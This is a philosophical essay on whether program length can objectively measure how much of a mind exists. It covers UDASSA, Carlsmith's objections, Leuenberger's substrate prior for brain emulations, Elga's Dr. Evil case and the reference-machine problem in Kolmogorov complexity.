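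### Carlsmith on worlds and claws

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long assessment of UDASSA in 2021. He is open to the universal distribution as a model of ideal reasoning but doubts that it helps much with questions about which observer you are. He describes the second part of the program as a claw that reaches into a simulated world and pulls out somebody's observations, and he separates two assumptions that supporters tend to run together:

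- The shortest programs that print your observations work by simulating a world and then extracting the observations from it.
- The text of such a program also divides neatly into a part for the world and a part for the claw.

The 1,540-bit figure above relies on both assumptions. The first could be true without the second, because a short program might use the same bits twice, for example by also treating the code for the laws of physics as a set of coordinates. The place with those coordinates would then take almost no extra bits to locate, and whoever lived there would have an enormous measure. Carlsmith finds the first assumption more plausible than the second. He reports that Christiano doesn't straightforwardly endorse this picture either.

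Even if we grant both assumptions, some people are easier to find than others. Carlsmith imagines a million identical people called Joe in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and a claw that finds them by room number. On the machine he uses, each extra binary digit divides the weight by three. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four (1010), so the Joe in room 1 has 27 times the measure of the Joe in room 10. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism" and sees nothing about the Joe in room 1 that would justify the extra measure.

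He illustrates the oddity with a bet. Somebody wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and you can't remember one waking during the other. On the same machine, you should be 75% confident that you are in room 1. You should accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, since it is worth $5 on average. But you would accept it in both rooms, so you would lose $40 each time somebody ran the experiment. Rice finds it equally strange that a person's measure could change as she walks around a park, merely because some spots are easier to specify.

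A supporter can reply that room numbers are only a toy example and that the real differences might be small. Some unevenness is also unavoidable if there are infinitely many Joes, as Dai had pointed out to Bostrom. It even has the advantage of giving less weight to brains that form by chance in a vast universe. These might outnumber ordinary brains, but they would be much harder to locate, just as a copy of *Hamlet* is harder to find in a library of all possible books than on a pedestal. Still, the infinite case doesn't justify counting the Joe in room 1 for more than his neighbour when there are only two of them. Treating people equally in finite worlds and unequally in infinite ones would look arbitrary, and you would have to know which kind of world you were in before you could compare two rooms.

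Carlsmith's other main complaint is that nobody knows what the shortest claw is. A claw that picks points in space gives thicker computers more measure, but one that picks whole computers might not. The same problem affects the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which an experimenter wakes Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. If all three wakings have addresses of the same length, the probability of heads is 1/3. Rice describes another possibility, in which one bit specifies the coin and tails needs a second bit to specify the waking. Heads then has a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

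LessWrong's *UDASSA* page partly defends the universal distribution on the grounds that no rival rule can beat it by more than a factor that depends on the rival's complexity. If another way of sampling observers takes 20 extra bits to specify, UDASSA gives each observer at least about a millionth of the probability that the other rule would. Over a long series of observations, this guarantees that poor starting probabilities eventually stop mattering, but it is little help to Beauty because she has to name a single probability now.

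Carlsmith also wonders why he isn't a quark. A claw that picks out quarks could be written in the vocabulary of physics, which the program already contains, while one that picks out observers needs much more complicated concepts. Finney's answer about the number 3 applies here too, but it assumes that we are observers. Carlsmith acknowledges that rival theories make the same assumption. He thinks UDASSA deserves more work but advises against basing important decisions on it, because applying it is mostly guesswork. His caution seems fair, and it applies to the thick computer as much as to his own puzzles, since the claim that thickness adds measure is a good guess about one kind of claw.

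### Minds simpler than their worlds

A commenter on Christiano's first post doubted that the shortest program for a mind always goes through the real universe. He asked whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics could be implicit in the thoughts of Socrates, or of a cow. If listing a cow's experience takes fewer bits than specifying the laws of physics and the cow's location in the universe, the shortest program won't generate the real universe, and might generate a much cruder world or none at all.

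Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, develops a related theory that gives this possibility a precise form. He assumes no external world and starts with observer states, which are finite strings of bits that record an observer's memory and current observations. The universal distribution gives the chance of each possible next state, so his theory, unlike UDASSA, links one moment to the next. He shows that an observer will eventually find that her observations fit simple probabilistic laws, as if she lived in an external world. Suppose Alice, a guinea pig in such a world, meets another guinea pig, Bob. The laws of Alice's world give probabilities for what she will see happen to Bob, and they might make it nearly certain that she will see him watch the sun rise tomorrow. Bob's state gives a second set of probabilities, for what he will experience next. Müller proves that the two sets almost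 certainly converge if Bob's record keeps growing and he never forgets anything. But if Bob's state is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world together with his location in it, Müller expects the two sets to differ greatly. Alice would still see Bob watching the sunrise, but Bob would probably experience something else. Müller calls the Bob she sees a "probabilistic zombie", though he says his theory is about the chances of what an observer sees next and leaves open what any state feels like.

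## Leuenberger's simulated room

In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Gabriel Leuenberger (2021) asks whether a brain and software that functions the same way have the same amount of conscious experience. He uses program length to compare minds on different substrates, and assumes that human experience, unlike that of a very simple animal, is too complex for its shortest program to produce it without simulating the universe. He concludes that a realistic digital emulation of a brain would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain itself.

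### Two doors

In Leuenberger's thought experiment, a penniless philosopher agrees to try out a scientist's new brain scanner for a large reward. She enters a room with a red door and a blue door. The scientist then tells her by video call that the scan has worked and that a supercomputer is now simulating her brain, her body and the room. The software contains a three-dimensional model of each brain cell and calculates the voltage across its membrane.

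She doesn't believe him, so he lets her talk to the simulated philosopher. After a long conversation, she is sure that the other one has her memories and thinks just as she does. Each insists that she is the original, but they eventually admit that neither of them can tell. The scientist then explains the doors:

| | Red door | Blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gets the money | Stays poor |
| Copy | Dies under torture | Ends painlessly, without noticing |

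The torture outweighs the money, so the philosopher should take the blue door if she is about equally likely to be the original or the simulated one. If she is a million times more likely to be the original, Leuenberger thinks she should take the red door. Suppose the money is worth 1 to her, the torture −100 and either outcome of the blue door 0. The red door is then the better choice if the odds of being the original are above 100 to 1. She can't learn the odds from anything in the room, so she needs a prior probability.

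### From the big bang to an experience

Leuenberger gets this probability from the shortest program that outputs the philosopher's whole conscious experience, which he calls Q. Q contains only what a mathematical structure could represent, such as which colours look similar, and leaves out "the redness of red". He also assumes that simple rules could compute everything that has ever happened in the universe, an idea called digital physics.

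Like Finney's two-part program, this one has to generate the universe and then find the philosopher in it. Leuenberger takes the second requirement from Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). Hutter's example is the endless string we get by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in a row. It contains every finite string, including a full description of our universe, but we can't use it to predict anything unless we know where in it we are. Stating our position takes about as many bits as describing the universe directly. Hutter therefore judges a theory by its own length plus the length of the instructions for locating the observer.

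Hutter uses the signals from an observer's senses as an example of her experience. In an earlier paper, Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, points out that damage to the visual cortex can change what a person experiences even if her eyes send the same signals. He therefore looks for the state of the whole brain. In the 2021 essay, the shortest program has four components:

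1. The first generates the history of the universe from the big bang onwards, down to the smallest events.
2. The second searches this history for the philosopher's mind.
3. The third works out from the physical events in that mind which computations it performed, probably at the level of neurons.
4. The fourth turns the description of those computations into Q.

Leuenberger compares how long each component would be if the philosopher were a brain with how long it would be if she were software. The first component is the same length in both cases, because the brain and the supercomputer are in the same universe. The fourth is almost the same length, because the two minds function alike. The second distinguishes her from other minds, but the number of bits this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds.

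That leaves the third component, which has to recognise moving electric charges in either case. In a brain, Leuenberger thinks, these charges are already close to the neural activity the program is looking for. In a computer they are binary currents, and the program needs much more information to interpret them as numbers that represent the shapes, positions and voltages of simulated neurons. With invented lengths, the comparison might look like this:

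| Component | Brain | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Universe | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 2. Location | 330 bits | 330 bits |
| 3. Physics to neural computation | 500 bits | 520 bits |
| 4. Neural computation to experience | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Total | 2,130 bits | 2,150 bits |

If the probability is 2^−K, a difference of 20 bits makes the philosopher 2^20, or 1,048,576, times more likely to be the brain. Leuenberger calls 20 bits "measly" because real software is far more complex. His philosopher takes the red door and collects the money.

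### How odds become amounts

Leuenberger uses an example to turn these odds into amounts of experience. Suppose a thousand people are at place A and ten are at place B, and you don't know where you are. You are about a hundred times more likely to be at A than at B, and A also contains about a hundred times as much consciousness. He infers that probability corresponds to the quantity of consciousness. His "substrate prior of consciousness" is a distribution over substrates that gives the probability of being a mind on each one, and therefore how much consciousness we should expect such a mind to have.

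We could also take a low number to mean that the emulation is probably not conscious at all. Leuenberger prefers to call it slightly conscious, because he wants to avoid concluding that a person believes she is conscious but isn't. He adds that for practical purposes we might still consider a mind with an extremely low quantity of consciousness a philosophical zombie, a being that acts like a person but has no experience.

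The 2014 paper applies a similar calculation to Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors, almost none of those that survive want to, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Leuenberger calls this a false trilemma. He multiplies the ratio of simulated to real people by a second ratio that depends on their substrates. If there were 2^30 simulated people for each real one, counting people alone would make us about a billion times more likely to be simulated than real. A 20-bit difference reduces that factor to about a thousand, and a 40-bit difference makes us about a thousand times more likely to be real.

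Leuenberger's conclusions don't apply to all artificial hardware. Neuromorphic chips have circuits built to work like neurons, so an emulation running on them without complicated software might be much easier to interpret. He thinks a mind on such chips, or on a quantum computer, could in principle be more conscious than a brain, but he gives no calculation for either.

This matters to anyone considering uploading her mind. The most feasible method, in his view, would destroy the original brain by cutting it into thin slices for scanning. A sick old person might accept this to live on without her illness, but if computers have a very low substrate prior, her life as an upload would be worth almost nothing. Someone with a non-destructive scanner might want to make copies of herself to do tedious work, but if the prior is relatively high, she could be inflicting great suffering on the copies.

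Others have suggested measuring minds by mass or energy use. In the comments on mako yass's *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding* (2021), a LessWrong post, Nora Belrose objected that more efficient machines would then have less measure even if the minds in them had the same experiences. Leuenberger's approach avoids this, since an efficient chip may be easy to interpret, but it has a similar problem that he doesn't discuss. If a programmer rewrote the emulator to run faster but made it harder to interpret, the simulated philosopher would have less experience, although nothing in her life had changed.

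### The copy takes the red door too

Leuenberger doesn't say what happens to the copy. His argument uses nothing that only the original knows, so the copy should find it just as convincing. She concludes that she is almost certainly made of neurons, goes through the red door and dies under torture. If a thousand philosophers took part, 2,000 minds would accept his argument and half of them would be wrong, whereas someone told that the odds are a million to one would normally expect to be wrong about once in a million times.

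Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, gives the opposite answer in a very similar case. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that people in the same world whose situations feel exactly the same should consider themselves equally likely to be any of them. Dr. Evil should therefore surrender, and by the same reasoning the philosopher should take the blue door. The two philosophers' experiences differ once they have talked to each other, but the scientist could leave out that conversation.

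To support his principle, Elga imagines that somebody duplicates a man called Al while he sleeps and tosses a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Only Al wakes up if it lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%. Together with two less controversial claims, this implies that if both had woken up, each should have given himself an even chance of being Al.

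Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this is circular. Suppose each would have been 90% confident of being Al if both had woken. When only one of them wakes, he should raise the probability of heads from 10% to 50%, because Al wakes only after heads. The probability stays at 10% only if he started with even odds of being Al, which is what Elga wanted to prove. Azhar and colleagues conclude that any starting probability is coherent, and that even odds are reasonable if there is no reason to prefer others. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also rejects Elga's principle, partly because he thinks such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. That criticism seems to apply to million-to-one odds as well.

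So Leuenberger can claim that program length is a reason to prefer other odds. But the same formula gives strange odds when we replace Al and his duplicate with the original philosopher and her emulation. Whoever wakes up should then be more than 99.999% sure that the coin landed heads. In a thousand runs, about 900 of those who woke up would be emulations who were practically certain of heads but wrong.

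Leuenberger could answer that we should count experience instead of people. Each of the 900 emulations has a millionth of a person's experience, so together they have less than a thousandth of one person's, and nearly all the experience belongs to minds that are right. But this answer assumes his conclusion. In his example of places A and B, each person counts equally, so counting people gives both the probability and the amount of consciousness. Counting the minds in the story of the two doors gives even odds.

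He could also say that counting minds has its own problems. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* objects to any method that samples from a set of observers, because no such set is well defined and consciousness isn't a yes-or-no property. This objection is serious for joined computers and unreliable gates, but less serious here because two minds have just had a long argument.

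Elga notes that if every mind counts equally, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. The philosophers could have countered with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". On Leuenberger's view, the race would be harder to win, at least with emulations. With a 20-bit difference, it would take about a million emulations to give the philosopher even odds of being the original.

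She could also ignore the odds and ask what she would want both minds to do, much as Dai recommended for his own example. If both outcomes count fully, the red door is worth 1 − 100 = −99, and she should choose the blue one. The red door is better only if she cares much less about what happens to the copy, for example because she thinks its torture contains a millionth as much pain. The argument then depends entirely on Leuenberger's claim about quantity, and his odds don't give her an independent reason to believe that claim.

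### Reading the simulator's own code

Leuenberger attributes most of the difference between the two programs to the complexity of the simulator. But even if the simulator's software is ten million bits long, the third component could interpret it without containing its own copy. The first component has already generated the whole history of the universe, including the supercomputer and the software in its memory, so the third component could read the software from there, just as a program could fetch an encrypted mind's key from the past.

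Leuenberger doesn't raise this objection, but his 2014 paper seems to allow the shortcut. Its formulas measure how many bits it takes to extract a mind when the whole physical history is available, and the extraction program can do any calculation on that history. Once the program has found the computer, picking a starting point in a memory of 10^18 bits takes about 60 bits. If instructions for using the software take another 1,000 bits, the difference is only about a thousand bits, and making the software longer would hardly increase it.

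A defender can reply that a thousand bits is still far more than 20, and that the program still needs a rule for recognising which numbers represent neurons, since the stored code only turns numbers into other numbers. This is a good reply if the brain is easier to interpret, which is far from obvious. The program starts from the smallest physical events, so to find a single voltage in a brain it has to average over the positions of a great many ions around an irregular membrane, whereas the emulator stores the voltage as a number. If interpreting the emulation took 20 bits fewer than interpreting the brain, the philosopher would be a million times more likely to be the copy.

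The second component could matter too. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, whereas picking out the copy might take none, if it is the only emulation in the world. This would outweigh a 20-bit difference in the third component by 13 bits and make her about 8,000 times more likely to be the copy. A program could avoid most of the 33 bits by first finding the supercomputer and then tracing the scan back to the original brain.

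Leuenberger expects the difference in the third component to be much larger than anything in the second, but he bases this on the length of the software, and the program may not need to contain that software. He admits that an accurate calculation would require the final theory of physics, a way to represent Q and a full understanding of the brain. The lengths also depend on the choice of reference machine. Until someone at least shows which program is shorter, his argument doesn't give the philosopher a reason to prefer the red door.

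### What neither mind can report

The two philosophers will give the same answers if we ask how bright the red door looks or how frightened they are. Neither would notice if she had a millionth of the other's experience. Leuenberger accepts that no experiment could decide between theories about this. The only evidence anyone has is her own present state of mind. He therefore thinks that a mixture of all possible theories, weighted toward simpler ones, might be the final theory of the subject, because nothing could ever improve it. For the same reason, no evidence could show that the mixture is wrong.

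When the philosophers open the red door, they may seem to get opposite evidence about which odds are correct. The original finds the money, which is about twice as likely on Leuenberger's odds as on even odds. The copy finds the torture chamber, which is about half a million times more likely on even odds than on Leuenberger's. The scientist learns nothing about the odds, because he knows in advance that one philosopher will get the money and the other will be tortured, whichever odds are correct.

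A defender can point out that a headcount is just as hard to detect from the inside, since nobody can feel whether she has an exact duplicate in another galaxy. He can add that scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. They do, but one reason to trust this habit is that it has generally led to correct predictions, whereas every copy who follows it through the red door makes a false prediction.

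### The principle of substrate non-discrimination

If digital minds have very little experience, how we treat them may seem to matter very little. Bostrom (2001) argued in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* that substrate is morally irrelevant if it makes no difference to how someone functions or to their consciousness, and compared "carbon-chauvinism" to racism. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky turned this into the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in substrate.

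Leuenberger suggests replacing "same conscious experience" with "same quantity of conscious experience". Bostrom and Yudkowsky might not object, since they say substrate can matter if it affects sentience. Bostrom also accepts that experiences can differ in quantity alone, but in his examples this required a difference in how the machines worked, such as less reliable gates. Leuenberger's two minds both work perfectly well and differ only in that one is harder to describe.

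Leuenberger says that if computers turned out to have a relatively low substrate prior, we wouldn't have to worry about fully exploiting the minds in them. In 2014 he considered designing a substrate with an extremely low factor for this purpose. He added that synthetic minds should have appropriate rights until somebody has built such a substrate and calculated its factor. This caution seems right, particularly since nobody can yet do the calculation.

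His measure could also discriminate between people, although he doesn't discuss this. Suppose a patient has an implant that replaces some damaged brain tissue, and interpreting the implant adds 20 bits to her shortest program. She would have about a millionth as much experience as before the operation, and her pain would presumably matter about a millionth as much. The program might avoid the extra bits by inferring the implant's function from the surrounding neurons, but this would be harder with a large implant.

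Suppose surgeons replace all her neurons with chips, one at a time, as in the fading-qualia argument. If recognising neurons takes 500 bits and recognising chips takes 520, the program needs only one rule when her brain is all neurons or all chips. Halfway through, it might need both rules, which take 1,020 bits. Her measure would then be 2^−520 of what it was at the start, and would rise again to about a millionth of its starting value by the end, yet she would say throughout that nothing had changed. A single rule that recognised anything that did a neuron's job would avoid this dip, but it would give brains and chips nearly the same measure.

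## Whether program length can give an objective measure

Leuenberger's philosopher took the red door because of a difference of 20 bits, but the number of bits depends on the reference machine used to count them. Almond, Tomasik and Finney need a reference machine too. If how much of a mind exists is a fact about the world, either something has to single out the right machine or the choice has to make no difference. A well-known theorem seems to show that the choice makes very little difference.

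### What the invariance theorem guarantees

We can run a Python program in LISP by writing a Python interpreter in LISP and putting it in front of the program. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every program. So the shortest LISP program that outputs a given string is never longer than the shortest Python program for it plus the interpreter. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

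This is the invariance theorem. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered it independently in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. For two reference machines U and V:

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c, for every string s

The constant c depends on the machines but not on the string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) adds that the theorem does not apply to some universal machines because they require programs in a wasteful format.

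The constant c hardly matters for a long enough string. If c is 1,000 bits and a string's shortest program is a billion bits long, the lengths on the two machines differ by at most about one part in a million. But when we compare two minds, we use the difference between two lengths, and each bit of that difference doubles the odds.

Imagine that two computers, A and B, each run a simulated person, and that the shortest programs that find these people have the following lengths:

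| | Finding the person in A | Finding the person in B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On machine U | 60 bits | 80 bits | 2^20 to 1 for A |
| On machine V | 90 bits | 70 bits | 2^20 to 1 for B |

These lengths are consistent with the theorem as long as c is at least 30. Somebody who doesn't know which of the two people she is should be almost certain that she is in A if she measures program length on U, and in B if she measures it on V. Switching machines changes the odds by a factor of 2^40, about a trillion. In the worst case, the switch adds c bits to one length and takes c bits from the other, so the theorem can guarantee that a ranking will stay the same only if the gap is larger than 2c.

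The constant c can be as large as we like. Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and record the results as a string s. A natural computer given random input will almost certainly have only about a 2^−1,000,000 chance of printing s. Now we build a rigged computer that prints s if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it ignores that bit and runs the rest as the natural computer would. The rigged computer is universal, and on random input it prints s at least half the time.

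We can rig a machine in favour of Searle's wall in the same way, by building in the enormous table for finding a human mind in the wall's molecules and having the machine apply it whenever a program starts with 0. The wall then needs a finder of only one bit, while the finder for a brain grows by just one bit, so by this measure the wall contains far more of a mind than the brain does. Müller says that algorithmic information theory offers no obvious way to distinguish a natural universal computer from an unnatural one. It therefore gives us no obvious grounds for excluding the rigged machine, even if, as Copeland might argue, whoever built it has already done the computing.

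Even our clearest examples of simplicity depend on the machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a hypothetical machine designed to print a row of zeros much less often than any other string of the same length. On that machine, the row of zeros would count as the most complex string of its length.

### Almond's search for an unbiased language

Almond tried to solve this problem in an essay called "What is a Low Level Language", which Reducing Suffering lists among his archived work. In the discussion under steven0461's post, he explained that he wanted a language with as little built-in information as possible, and so without any prejudice towards particular uses. Programmers usually use "low-level" differently, for a language close to the instructions that the hardware carries out. Almond proposed to find his language by testing languages against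 each other, without referring to any third language, to hardware or to physics.

His test uses the fact that we can write an interpreter for one language in another. We start with some language and collect all the programs up to a certain length that are interpreters. We then do the same with the languages they interpret, and so on, while gradually raising the length limit. A language counts as low-level if the languages in the resulting mixture can implement it with short programs. A language with a million random bits built in should do badly, because almost any other language would need a million bits to implement it.

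Unfortunately, a language can be designed to skew the test. A LessWrong commenter constructed a family of such languages, starting with one we can call X8. If an X8 program starts with eight zeros, the rest of it is read in an ordinary language. The empty program implements X8 itself, and all remaining programs implement X9. X9 works the same way, except that a program needs nine zeros to reach the ordinary language and most programs implement X10.

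Only one program in 256 leads out of the family at the first step, then one in 512, then one in 1,024, and so on. These fractions add up to less than 1%, so if we start the test with X8, nearly all the languages it collects belong to the family. Each of them can implement X8 with an empty program, so by this test, X8 is the lowest-level language. The result depends on the language we start with, and Almond wanted to remove that kind of dependence.

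Another commenter, in steven0461's thread, doubted that Almond really wanted a language without prejudice. The commenter said Almond needed a language that gives long descriptions to things that are complicated in reality, which is also a prejudice. This seems right, because we object to the rigged computer for making a random string look simple, and we can't make that objection without already having some idea of what is simple.

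### Random emulation

Finney ran into the same difficulty on the everything-list. Meeker had asked him how a program could produce a universe independently of any computer, since the same bits do different things on different machines. Finney answered by imagining all possible computers as well as all possible programs. *Everything Physical is Based on Consciousness* (Meeker, 2005) quotes and criticises this answer. Finney admitted that he would then need a measure over computers. For strings of bits, the obvious choice is to make each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, but he could find nothing similar for computers. He took hope from the fact that "almost all" computers give a universe about the same complexity, then noticed that "almost all" already assumes a measure over computers.

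Müller tried to derive such a measure from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. The rigged computer can emulate the natural one after reading one bit, a 1. But the natural computer has to read about a million bits to emulate the rigged one, because it needs all of s.

To turn this into a measure, Müller feeds a universal computer random bits one at a time. After each bit, the computer treats the rest of its input as some computer would, often a different one, and Müller counts this as a move from the first computer to the second. The moves form a random walk through the universal computers. If both possible bits lead to a universal computer, each has probability one-half. If only one does, the walk takes that one. If the walk visited each computer with a fixed long-run frequency, these frequencies (the "stationary distribution") would give every computer a weight that didn't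 depend on where the walk began. We could then use these weights to average a string's probability over all computers.

A simplified case shows why this is attractive. Suppose there were only two computers, and at each step the walk moved from the rigged one to the natural one with probability 1/2, and back with probability 2^−1,000,000. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance, so the rigged computer would get only 2^−999,999 times the weight of the natural one. The average probability of s would be about 2^−999,999, twice what the natural computer gives it, so the rigging would make s look only one bit simpler.

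But Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. He constructs an endless sequence of computers, M1, M2, M3, ..., that works much like the family of X languages. M1 reads one bit. If the bit is 0, M1 turns into an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise it turns into M2. M2 reads two bits and turns into the ordinary computer only if both are 0. M3 reads three bits, and so on.

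The walk therefore continues along the sequence with probability 1/2 at M1, 3/4 at M2, 7/8 at M3 and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches M1 has at least that chance of moving along the sequence forever. Every universal computer can emulate M1, so the walk can enter the sequence from anywhere. The probability of finding the walk at any particular computer shrinks towards zero, and there are no long-run frequencies to use as weights.

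Müller does get a stationary distribution if he restricts the class of computers. In his example, he picks a short string as a reset word and a universal computer as a home, and admits only computers that start behaving like the home computer whenever the reset word appears in their input. If the word has ten bits, the walk always has at least one chance in 1,024 of reaching the home computer over the next ten steps, so it keeps returning there.

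Within such a class, every string has a definite probability that doesn't depend on which computer the walk starts from. The averaging can also remove some of the biases of individual computers. Suppose each computer in a class has a counterpart that prints the same outputs with the 0s and 1s exchanged. If the class has a stationary distribution, 10111 and 01000 must have the same probability, even though a single computer might make one of them much more likely than the other.

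But somebody has to choose the class. Müller shows that if one class works, we can rename the outputs of all its computers and get another class that works equally well. The renaming can be any computable rule that pairs each string with exactly one string. One such rule swaps the string that represents a person's experience with a string of random noise and leaves all other strings unchanged. In the new class, the noise has the probability that the experience had in the old one.

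Müller gives a second proof, based on renaming outputs, that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all computers. Renaming the outputs leaves this set unchanged, so every string would have to be as probable as infinitely many others. Their probabilities could add up to 1 or less only if they were all zero.

Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the choice of machine must fail. That goes further than his theorems, which concern computers that emulate one another. Objecting that it is contrived to swap an experience with noise doesn't eliminate the choice. The swap is contrived in the sense that its rule has to contain both strings and so has a long description, but we would need a machine to measure that length. Müller later used the universal distribution in his theory of observer states, where the choice matters less because an observer's record keeps growing.

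### Choices that come before the counting

Even with a machine that everyone accepted, we couldn't start counting until we had made several other choices.

One choice is how to describe the physical system. Müller gives the example of a box of gas, where we could list the molecules' positions before their velocities or after them. Switching between these formats amounts to renaming strings, so it can change program lengths just as switching machines can. We also have to decide how much detail to include. If we round every position to the nearest micrometre, the cell bodies of neurons remain visible but the transistors in a modern chip disappear. A finder could then hardly locate a mind in the chip, however simple its program was.

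We also have to say where the system ends. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that there is no such boundary in physics, because everything we might call a system keeps interacting with its surroundings. When we treat a grandfather clock as a mechanism for telling the time, we include the forces between its gears and ignore the electromagnetic fields that also move its hands very slightly.

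In Percy's main example, a blind person types a maths question into a laptop. The laptop shows something on its screen, and a robot reads the screen, does a further calculation and speaks the answer. For this person, the algorithm that matters runs through both the laptop and the robot. The signal changes from electricity to light on its way to the robot, but that doesn't have to mean there are two algorithms, because the laptop might also use magnetism or pulses of light internally and we don't divide it up for that reason.

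This choice affects Almond's measure, as the case of the encryption key in the notebook showed, but not Finney's.

Within the boundary, we have to choose which parts are the inputs and outputs. A laptop computes one function if its output is the picture on the screen and another if its output is the speed of its fan. We also have to decide what the states mean. Suppose a gate produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. If high means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate. "High means 1" is as short as "high means 0", so program length gives us no reason to prefer either.

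Percy doesn't think such examples refute computationalism. He allows that some complex algorithms might avoid the problem, though he thinks no existing theory has specified one. This fits Tomasik's point that long programs have fewer sensible interpretations. But Percy rejects the suggestion that an observer could decide which interpretation is correct. Laptop users can decide what the symbols on their screens mean. If a person's consciousness depended on someone else's interpretation in the same way, an onlooker could change whether she was conscious, and we would still have to explain the onlooker's own consciousness.

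Finally, we have to decide which outputs count as minds. Finney wants a brain scan in a standard format, and Leuenberger wants a mathematical description of a whole experience. Suppose one format records the voltage of every neuron and another records only the times at which neurons fire. An emulation that stores voltages might have a shorter finder than one that stores firing times under the first format, but a longer one under the second. A small difference of this kind would be enough to outweigh Leuenberger's 20 bits. Program length can't settle which outputs count either, because the shortest programs print simple outputs such as the number 3.

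### Lengths that nobody can compute

Once we have made all these choices, every string has a definite Kolmogorov complexity, but no program can calculate it for every string. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. The second program would consist of the first one, the number one million and a few instructions, which together might come to 10,000 bits. It would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

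We can still approximate a string's complexity from above, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out. We run all the short programs side by side, a step at a time, and the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far is an upper limit. But some programs will still be running, and we have no general way to tell whether one of them will eventually print the string or run forever.

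If the shortest finders we know are 60 bits for A and 80 bits for B, we haven't shown that A contains more of a mind, because someone might later discover a 50-bit finder for B. To rule that out, we would have to show that every program of 60 bits or fewer fails to find the mind in B. There are about 2 × 10^18 strings of those lengths to check, and some of them might never stop running.

This is a smaller problem for walls. Most strings have no short description, so if the motions of the molecules in a wall are random, there is almost certainly no short finder, even if nobody can prove it for a particular wall.

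Uncomputability is also a different problem from the choice of machine, because a quantity can be objective even if nobody can find out what it is. If uncomputability were the only problem, the philosopher in front of the two doors would have a correct answer that she couldn't work out. But if there is no correct machine, no correct answer exists for her to find.

### Looking for a natural machine

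One response is to keep looking for a natural universal machine. Most people who compare Müller's two computers agree about which is the natural one, perhaps because of something we haven't yet defined. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* treats the existence of a natural universal machine as an open question. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine one of the outstanding problems of the field. It argues that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a code for programs, and that a particular code is easier to defend as natural than a particular machine. That may help people to agree, but Müller's renaming applies to codes as well.

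*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) considers using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would then be the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. One advantage is that nobody chose the laws of physics. But to turn volumes into weights, we would have to choose how much extra volume halves a weight, and choosing a cubic nanometre would give very different odds from choosing a cubic micrometre. The proposal also doesn't fit Almond's or Finney's aims. Almond wanted a test that made no reference to physics, and Finney's programs are supposed to explain why there is a physical universe, so he can't use that universe as the reference machine.

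*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* also mentions an earlier proposal to learn a reference machine on which good programs are short. This makes sense for an agent that is rewarded when its programs work well, but nobody gets feedback about how much of a mind exists. Mallah hoped that the Born rule could test measures, but two reference machines could give the same predictions for every quantum experiment and still give different results for A and B.

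### Trusting only large differences

Another response is to accept that there are many reasonable machines and rely only on comparisons on which they all agree. Kolmogorov seems to have had something like this in mind. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* quotes his view that estimates from different "reasonable" machines should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

Suppose reasonable machines differ by at most 300 bits about any one length. The gap between two lengths can then change by up to 600 bits. Here is what that does to some of the earlier comparisons, most of which used invented numbers:

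| Comparison | Original gap | Possible gap on other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Finney's brain and rock | 999,970,000 bits for the brain | 999,969,400 to 999,970,600 for the brain |
| A computer that runs a mind and a wall | 940 bits for the computer | 340 to 1,540 for the computer |
| A mind before and after encryption with a 128-bit key | 128 bits for the unencrypted mind | From 472 for the encrypted mind to 728 for the unencrypted one |
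| Leuenberger's philosopher | 20 bits for the original | From 580 for the copy to 620 for the original |

The most important result, that walls and rocks contain a negligible amount of any human mind, still holds. This is an achievement, since Putnam and Searle used such objects to argue against computationalism. Leuenberger's result holds only if the gap is much larger than 20 bits, as he expects.

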